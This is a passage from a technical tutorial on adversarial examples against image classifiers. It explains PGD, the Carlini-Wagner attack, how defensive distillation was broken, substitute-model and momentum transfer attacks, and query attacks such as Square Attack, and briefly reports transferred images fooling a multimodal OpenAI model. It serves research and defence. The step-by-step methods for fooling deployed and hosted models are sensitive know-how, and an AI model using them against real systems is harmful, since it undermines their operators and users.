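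PGD also works with any loss that has a gradient. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but it fails when a model is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A loss based on the difference between two logits avoids this. With such a loss, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 46.8% on their CIFAR-10 model, close to the 45.8% they got with cross-entropy.

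### Is linearity the reason?

All these attacks work because small changes can add up, but researchers disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive to them. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the sensitivity to linearity. They argued that most networks consist of nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so a network should behave much like the toy model with 3,072 inputs. They cited FGSM's success as evidence, since an attack that assumes linearity shouldn't work so well on a highly curved function. They also cited the nonlinear RBF network, which assigned almost no confidence to its errors.

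There is also evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along different directions. An image and its FGSM version usually lay on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the assumption behind the linear explanation. That goes a little too far, because a count of pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes, and a line with many slight bends can still be almost straight. PGD's advantage over FGSM is better evidence that curvature matters.

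The linear explanation also doesn't account for why training produces weights that are large compared with the margins. High dimension makes large effects possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the toy model's weights were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the signed step would move the score by only 0.096, and an image with a margin of 0.5 would be safe. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin argued that the answer lies in the position of the boundary between classes, which can tilt so that it runs close to the data, in directions in which natural images hardly vary.

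### Faint patterns that really do predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are sensitive to faint patterns because those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation holds under the worst change to the image that the budget allows. Some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using them because it scores the model only on how well it labels unaltered images.

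To test this, they took each training image, chose a new class for it and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class, so a picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

When the new classes were chosen at random, the fresh network labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had a fixed replacement, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned to recognise the visible dogs would then call dogs cats in the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also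 occur in unaltered images of the replacement class.

This is strong evidence that useful, non-robust features exist and that attacks can use them, but it doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the patterns should be called useful features, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images.

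A layer of a neural network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then have to overlap, so changing one also changes others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the most damaging change from these overlaps. The changes that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes scored 0). They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

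In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. He made 30 features strong, to represent robust features, and 70 weak, to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tried, while ordinary networks kept every feature at two of them. However, the design partly determined this result, because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones and an attack could easily overwhelm the weak ones.

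### How much of image space a class takes up

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. It considers the set of images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, including pictures of dogs, so a small change is enough to move the image into the set.

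Each sample from the set starts as an image of random noise, which is adjusted along the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it shows a cat. Two methods then estimate the number of dimensions from these samples. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main axes of the samples. The nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest samples, and gives only a lower bound when there are many dimensions.

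| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| those an ordinary network assigns to a class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| natural photographs of a class | about 10 | about 20 |

The paper's main figure compares 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions with about 20 for natural images, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large by either one.

A simplified calculation supports the link to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with an ellipsoid and found that its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. They predicted this trend, but a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is four times the longest change that the usual budget of 8/255 allows, so the ellipsoid can't explain why attacks succeed within that budget.

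Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets lay farther from random noise. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of natural photographs. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios between 80 and 140 and looked like those animals. Most other samples looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

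These results are consistent with the hypothesis, though they could have contradicted it. But a correlation across existing networks can't show that fewer dimensions make a network robust, because robust training might cause both independently.

The way the samples were made is also a problem. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 by the same formula. An ordinary network classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and have about the same participation ratio. A robust network needs a larger change, which leaves less of the noise. The participation ratio may therefore largely measure how much an attack has to change an image, which is close to what robust accuracy already measures. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and got much the same dimensions for a string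 of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison with people is also uneven. A person would still call a cat picture a cat with faint noise added, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. The set of images that people would accept as cats is therefore much larger than a collection of cat photographs. A better test of the hypothesis would be to train networks so that the set of images they accept for each class has fewer dimensions, without showing them adversarial examples, and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

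## Attacks that seek the smallest change: Carlini-Wagner and its relatives

FGSM, BIM and PGD search for a change that fools the model within a budget set in advance. Another family of attacks has no budget. These attacks search for the adversarial example nearest to the original image, and their result is the distance between the two. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 100 attack implementations, calls these minimum-norm attacks and calls attacks like PGD fixed-budget attacks.

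Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example lies farther away than that budget, so a set of these distances gives the robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if a model labels five images correctly and their nearest adversarial examples lie at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, its robust accuracy on those images is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1.

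However, an attack finds only an upper bound on the true distance, because a closer adversarial example may exist. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the attacks of that time sometimes "drastically overestimate" this distance. A weak minimum-norm attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, as a weak PGD attack does.

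### From a flat boundary to a curved one

For a linear model with two classes, nobody has to search, because there is an exact formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divide the size of the score by a norm of the weights w:

- smallest L2 change = |score| / ‖w‖₂
- smallest L-infinity change = |score| / ‖w‖₁

In the toy model with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the weights have an L2 norm of 0.554 and an L1 norm of 30.72. An attacker therefore needs an L2 change of about 0.90, or an L-infinity change of about 0.0163 (4.2/255), to bring the pig image's score from 0.5 to 0. The usual CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget of 8/255 is nearly twice the L-infinity change needed, but the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is too small.

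The boundaries of a real network are curved, so DeepFool approaches them in steps. At each step, it treats the network as linear around the current image and makes the smallest L2 change that would reach the nearest boundary with another class under this approximation. It repeats this until the label changes. DeepFool can miss the nearest adversarial example because it never revises earlier steps, but it is fast. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image and found changes about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

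Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 search, called L-BFGS after its optimisation algorithm, took more than 50 seconds per image on the same network and found slightly longer changes. It minimised a weighted sum of the length of the change and the cross-entropy loss for a chosen wrong label, trying different weights until it found a small change that worked.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), keeps the number of altered pixels low. It uses gradients to estimate which pair of pixels would most increase the target class's score and reduce the others', sets both pixels to an extreme value, and repeats. It succeeded 97% of the time and altered 4% of the input values on average.

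### The Carlini-Wagner objective, term by term

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the weighted sum from L-BFGS but changed nearly everything else. Given an image x and a target class t, their L2 attack looks for the image x′ that minimises:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The distance term, ‖x′ − x‖₂², is the squared L2 length of the change. The function f is a margin loss, equal to the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. In the earlier three-class example, the pig photograph had logits of 4 for pig, 1 for airliner and 0 for cat. If the target is airliner, f starts at 4 − 1 = 3 and falls to 0 when the airliner logit equals the pig logit.

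The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far f can fall. With κ = 0, f stops at 0, so a further lead for airliner doesn't lower it, and the distance term moves the image back towards the original until it is only just misclassified. With κ = 5, f can keep falling until airliner leads every other class by 5, at which point it is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. A larger κ requires a larger change. In the toy model, κ = 0.5 doubles the required L2 change from 0.90 to 1.80.

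Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and searching over wᵢ, which can be any number. (Here w is unrelated to the model's weights.) The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every wᵢ gives a valid pixel. This lets them use Adam, a standard optimiser with momentum, without clipping the image after each step, which would disturb the momentum. In their tests on MNIST, though, clipping worked about as well, with a mean L2 distance for random targets of 3.41, against 3.47 with tanh.

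The changes are sometimes so small that rounding each pixel to one of the 256 permitted brightness values undoes the attack. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image fooled the classifier.

### Searching for c

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalizes failing to reach the target class. If c is too low, the best change can leave the label as it was. In the toy model, if we treat the score as pig's lead over airliner, the best change for c = 2 has an L2 length of 0.55 and leaves the score at 0.19, so the label is still "pig". From about c = 3.26 upwards, the best change has a length of 0.90 and ends at the boundary.

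A much larger c does no harm in the toy model, but in a real network it makes the first steps lower f as fast as possible, regardless of distance, and the search can end up far from the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes grew larger.

Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c achieved for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

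### Why logits work better than probabilities

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the objective function f. Two differed only in whether they subtracted logits or probabilities. On MNIST with random targets, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 44% of the time. With the hardest target for each image, the probability version succeeded 18% of the time.

No single weight c suits an objective based on the softmax probability, because the gradient of that probability changes too much during the search. As an image moves in a straight line from the original to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises roughly steadily, but its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. Near the original, the gradient of the probability is so small that c must be enormous for the search to move at all. Closer to the boundary, the gradient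 is far larger, and the same c makes the objective outweigh the distance term. For one such objective, Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

Cross-entropy, which L-BFGS used, also depends on the probabilities. Attacks using it succeeded every time, but with a mean distance of 4.35 instead of 3.47. Unlike the margin loss, cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence increases after the label has changed.

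### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly, because a count of altered pixels has no useful gradient. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel that contributed least to the result, freezes it at its original value and runs the attack again. It stops when changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to fool the classifier. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it.

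The gradient of the L-infinity norm is nonzero only for the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change until another becomes the largest, then alternates between the two. The L-infinity version of the attack therefore penalises every change larger than a threshold τ. Whenever it finds an adversarial example with all changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and tries again.

Carlini and Wagner compared the mean distances with those from earlier attacks on ordinary networks:

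| Norm and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, random target | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 |
| | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 58 |
| L2, easiest target | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| L-infinity, random target | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| | BIM, smallest budget that works | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The gains are large for L0 and L2 but small for L-infinity. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, BIM even produced slightly less distortion (about 0.008 against 0.009), despite the paper's claim that its own attacks produce less "in every case". Repeating a fixed-budget attack with different budgets can thus measure distances well.

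### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test a defence that had looked very strong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. At test time, the second network ran at T = 1.

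They reported that defensive distillation cut JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients that attacks rely on by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also worked against FGSM.

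The gradients were tiny simply because a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the pig photograph's logits become 400, 100 and 0, the probability of airliner at T = 1 is about 10⁻¹³⁰. Rounding turns that into zero and removes the gradient, as it can for PGD with cross-entropy. L-BFGS and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities therefore fail, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers now call this gradient masking.

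The version of JSMA that uses logits failed for another reason. It gives every class equal weight, so it may reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class that has no chance of being predicted, and larger logits make this worse. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restored FGSM's gradients, but the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

The same division was nearly enough to make JSMA work against defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) added two smaller changes, and the modified attack reached the chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network.

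The new attacks succeeded against the distilled networks on 100% of images in all three norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Since the attacks had no limit on the size of the change, the distances matter more than the success rate. For random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the benefit as almost nothing. That understates the CIFAR-10 result, but the mean distance to the easiest target there was still only 0.36, well below the usual L2 budget of 0.5. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, but the distances found by the L2 attack showed no trend.

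Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high κ and fed the resulting images to the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of the images fooled it.

### Carlini-Wagner or PGD?

PGD takes much less computation than the Carlini-Wagner attack. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts takes 2,000 steps. Many of the steps in Carlini and Wagner's search were probably unnecessary, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps of a round.

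Newer minimum-norm attacks need far fewer steps. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 passes through the model, enough for about 1,000 steps, and scored it out of 100 on how close its distances came to the smallest that any attack had found. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the top score was 92.9, shared by DDN, which sets the direction and length of the change separately, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was not in the top five, and the L-infinity version was among the five worst in its norm, with 62.5. Carlini-Wagner is meant to run much longer than this limit allowed, so its scores reflect its efficiency more than what it can eventually find.

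In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues propose testing defences with combinations of minimum-norm attacks, drawn from a pool of seven that excludes Carlini-Wagner. They argue that the field relies too much on testing at a single perturbation budget, because one model can be more robust than another at a small budget and less robust at a large one. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking when the budget changed. Many of those models had been trained for other norms, which may exaggerate the effect.

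PGD suits adversarial training because it is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples at every step. It also suits testing a defence that claims robustness up to a stated perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack is more useful when nobody has fixed a budget, or when one wants to know whether a model just misses its robustness target or fails at much smaller perturbations.

### Two attacks called "CW"

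The margin loss also works without the rest of the Carlini-Wagner attack. One can drop the distance term, c and the change of variables, and run PGD within a fixed budget to raise

max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} − Z(x′)ᵧ

where y is the correct label. The attack succeeds once this is above zero. The result is a fixed-budget attack that happens to use Carlini and Wagner's loss, and many papers call it "CW" or "C&W" too.

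Even the more precise labels are ambiguous. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), "CW∞" means the original L-infinity attack with its shrinking threshold. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), "C&W∞" means PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, following earlier published code. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses a clearer name for the PGD version, "PGDCW".

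*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as 47.51% under PGD with 100 steps, 48.19% under "C&W" and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The original C&W attack has no limit on distance and would bring almost any network close to 0%, so the attack behind the 48.19% must have had a limit. "C&W" could therefore mean either PGD with the margin loss or the L2 attack with a cut-off. If it means PGD, the small gap between the PGD and C&W columns compares two loss functions and does not measure how the network would fare against a search for the smallest L2 change.

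### What a detector has to notice

The two kinds of attack also change the image differently. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly 8 brightness steps, for an L2 length of about 1.74. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack needed a mean length of 0.33 for random targets on an ordinary network, which would be 1.5 steps per value if spread evenly. In practice, it changes some values more and others hardly at all. Because these changes are weaker and less uniform than FGSM's, a detector trained to recognise FGSM's noise may miss them.

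With κ = 0, however, the image sits at the boundary, and its two highest logits are almost equal. Such a near-tie is unusual for a clean photograph that the model recognises easily, so a detector could look for it. The attacker can remove the near-tie by raising κ, but this requires a larger change to the image. A detector that looks for only the near-tie or only the larger change will miss attacks that show the other sign.

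The size of the change may also explain why detectors can do well on one dataset and badly on another. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests, two detectors trained on examples from the L2 attack caught about 98% of new examples on MNIST, where the mean change is about five times as large as on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

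## Attacks without access to the model: transfer, MIM and queries

The attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they are meant to fool. Without these gradients, a black-box attacker can use a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack computes an adversarial example on a different model, called the surrogate or substitute. A query attack sends the target many slightly different images and learns from its outputs.

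### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that a transfer attack can work without the target's training data and without its scores. They uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted classifiers for its customers. The resulting model was 94.97% accurate and returned only labels. They then attacked it as an outsider would:

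1. Collect a few digits. One set contained 150 MNIST test images, and another contained 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target to label every image in the set.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label the target gave. Move every pixel value by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign, and add the new image to the set.
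5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 doubles the set each time, so six rounds turned the 100 drawn digits into 6,400 images. The step also concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, because the target's labels are most useful for training it there. Substitutes trained by querying images of random noise instead failed to learn.

The substitute that started from drawn digits labelled only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, but when Papernot and colleagues ran FGSM on it with a budget of 0.3, the target misclassified 78.72% of the resulting images. The substitute that started from MNIST images was 81.20% accurate, and the target misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial images. Both misclassification rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the target would have got wrong anyway. With logistic regression models as substitutes, the same method produced misclassification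 rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

Papernot and colleagues attribute these results to the similarity of the two models' decision boundaries, and they found that the substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's. One possible reason for the similarity is the faint but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later identified. Two networks that learn the same task can rely on the same patterns, and a change that imitates one of these shared patterns then fools both networks.

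The substitute doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression both made usable substitutes for every type of model studied except decision trees. Papernot and colleagues also say that the substitute's architecture matters little, though their own transfer rates on MNIST ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures.

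### MIM: adding momentum to the signed step

Low-resolution digits with a budget of 0.3 are an easy case. For ImageNet photographs, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted an attack that would transfer well without any queries to the target. Their momentum iterative method (MIM, also called MI-FGSM) is BIM with a memory of earlier gradients. It keeps a velocity vector g, which starts at zero, and repeats two updates:

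g ← μ · g + ∇loss(x′) / ‖∇loss(x′)‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)

The first line divides the current gradient by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. Gradients can vary greatly in size from one step to the next, and without this division a single large one could dominate the velocity. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old velocity remains. The attack is BIM when μ = 0. With μ = 1, the velocity is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and this setting gave about the best transfer. The second line moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the velocity's sign. Dong and colleagues used 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget.

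In this example, BIM and MIM change two pixel values, a and b, with a budget of 16 brightness steps, 1.6 steps per move, and μ = 1. For simplicity, we assume that both attacks use the same three gradients. The gradient for a is always positive, but the gradient for b changes sign.

| Step | Gradient (a, b) | Normalised | Velocity | BIM moves b by | MIM moves b by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | +1.6 | +1.6 |
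| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (0.7, −0.3) | (1.3, 0.1) | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | (8, 2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (2.1, 0.3) | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The velocity for a grows to 2.1, while the velocity for b stays small because its gradients partly cancel. At step 2, the gradient for b changes sign, but the velocity carried over from step 1 is larger, so MIM keeps changing b in the same direction. With μ = 0.5, the velocity for b at that step would be 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, and MIM would reverse direction as BIM does.

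Momentum is a drawback when the first gradients are misleading. In the earlier example of a curved loss, an attacker who recomputed the gradient after every step succeeded at the sixth step. MIM with μ = 1 would overshoot before turning round and need eight steps.

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models labelled correctly, with a budget of 16/255. These are the success rates of adversarial examples computed on Inception v3:

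| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MIM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

BIM always fooled the surrogate but transferred worse than FGSM. MIM fooled the surrogate just as reliably and transferred roughly twice as often as BIM. With other surrogates, BIM sometimes transferred better than FGSM, but MIM transferred better than both for every pair of models.

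The method also won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017 (the conference now called NeurIPS). The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set budgets between 4 and 16 brightness steps, and ran every team's adversarial images through every submitted defence. For the untargeted contest, Dong's team ran MIM on eight models at once.

### Why extra steps can hurt transfer

Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and the unknown target as the test. Each extra BIM step fits the image more closely to the surrogate's boundary, including small irregular regions that other models don't share. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example in which the transfer attack crosses the surrogate's boundary but not the target's.

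Two measurements support this account. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, BIM's transfer rate gradually fell while MIM's stayed high. Successive MIM steps also pointed in more similar directions than BIM's did, which should help the attack pass through the irregular regions.

Part of MIM's advantage may come simply from making a larger total change than BIM under the same L-infinity budget, as Dong and colleagues also mention. When each of ten steps uses a tenth of the budget, a pixel value reaches its limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. BIM's reversals leave many values short of the limit. In the three-step example, MIM moves b by 4.8 and BIM by only 1.6. FGSM moves every value to its limit, which may be one reason it often transfers better than BIM despite being the weaker white-box attack.

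### Several surrogates, and varied images

Using more surrogates should help an adversarial example to transfer, just as more training data helps a model to generalise. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, ran MIM on the average and tested the resulting examples on a fourth network. Against Inception v3, this succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%. MIM with six surrogates succeeded between 23% and 40% of the time against models that had undergone an early form of adversarial training.

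Later attacks get a similar effect from one surrogate by varying the image before each gradient calculation. A change that raises the loss for many versions of an image is less likely to be specific to that surrogate. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image, the translation-invariant method (TIM) shifts it, and the scale-invariant method (SIM) multiplies its pixel values by different factors. Admix blends in a little of an image from another class.

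Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under shared conditions. Most of the tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Two of the targets in the table, ViT and Swin, are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks like ResNet-50.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
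|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| MIM | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| DIM | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Admix | 67.7% | 32.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, combines many image transformations with random changes to the adversarial example. Its results show that transfer between very different architectures can now be nearly as reliable as a white-box attack, at least with this perturbation budget, which is four times the usual one for ImageNet. Attacks that average gradients over many altered copies take more computation, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much they use.

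The last column overstates the attacks' effect, because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, including those that the model gets wrong without an attack. The first five attacks differ greatly in strength but all score about 40% against the adversarially trained model, so most of those "successes" are probably ordinary errors. OPS clearly causes additional errors.

Targeted transfer remains much harder. OPS made ViT output a chosen wrong label for only 13.0% of images. The best attack on ViT, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, succeeded on 41.5% of images.

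Transferred images can also fool models that do more than assign labels. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Zaremba and colleagues of o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model that has since been superseded. Images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot fooled o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the largest amount of reasoning shown.

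### Attacks that use the target's scores

Query attacks are called score-based if the target returns a score or probability for each class, and decision-based if it returns only the label.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the score-based attacker's task as reducing the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring other class to below zero, within a perturbation budget and a maximum number of queries. The attacker learns from each query whether the last change helped, and by how much.

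The earliest of these attacks on neural networks estimate the gradient and then use it much as a white-box attack would. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes one pixel value at a time. If eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number, then

gᵢ ≈ [loss(x + h·eᵢ) − loss(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Estimating the full gradient this way takes two queries per input value, which is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 300,000 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. ZOO therefore updates only some of the values at each step.

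An attack that Ilyas and others published in 2018 uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to change all the values at once. It draws k random directions u₁, u₂, … , uₖ and combines them:

g ≈ 1/(2σk) · Σⱼ [loss(x + σuⱼ) − loss(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

Here σ is the size of the test change. Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight in the sum, and those that lower it get a negative weight. The attacker then takes a PGD step along the estimate. Testing fifty directions takes 100 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting estimate typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, but this is still far better than a random direction. Later attacks need fewer queries because they reuse estimates from previous steps and assume that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

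Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, which proposes a change and keeps it only if it helps. The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel either up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it throughout the square.
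3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

If the squares start at 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, they measure 7 × 7 pixels. The attack halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries, so it ends with single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches, and they chose stripes because they found such networks especially sensitive to stripes. Nearly every pixel value stays at the limit of its budget throughout, so the attack wastes no queries on tiny changes.

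Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared Square Attack with SimBA and their own attack, RIBA. SimBA adds or subtracts one randomly chosen direction at a time. RIBA stores the results of earlier queries, trains a small network to predict how well a change will work, and uses these predictions to choose the next change. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

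| Target and budget | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The means are well above the medians because a few difficult images take many queries. Square Attack's median was 31 on Inception v3, a convolutional network, and 102 on the transformer. Krone and colleagues attribute the difference to the stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed before vision transformers appeared. Even so, about a hundred queries or fewer are typically enough to fool an undefended image classifier that reveals its scores.

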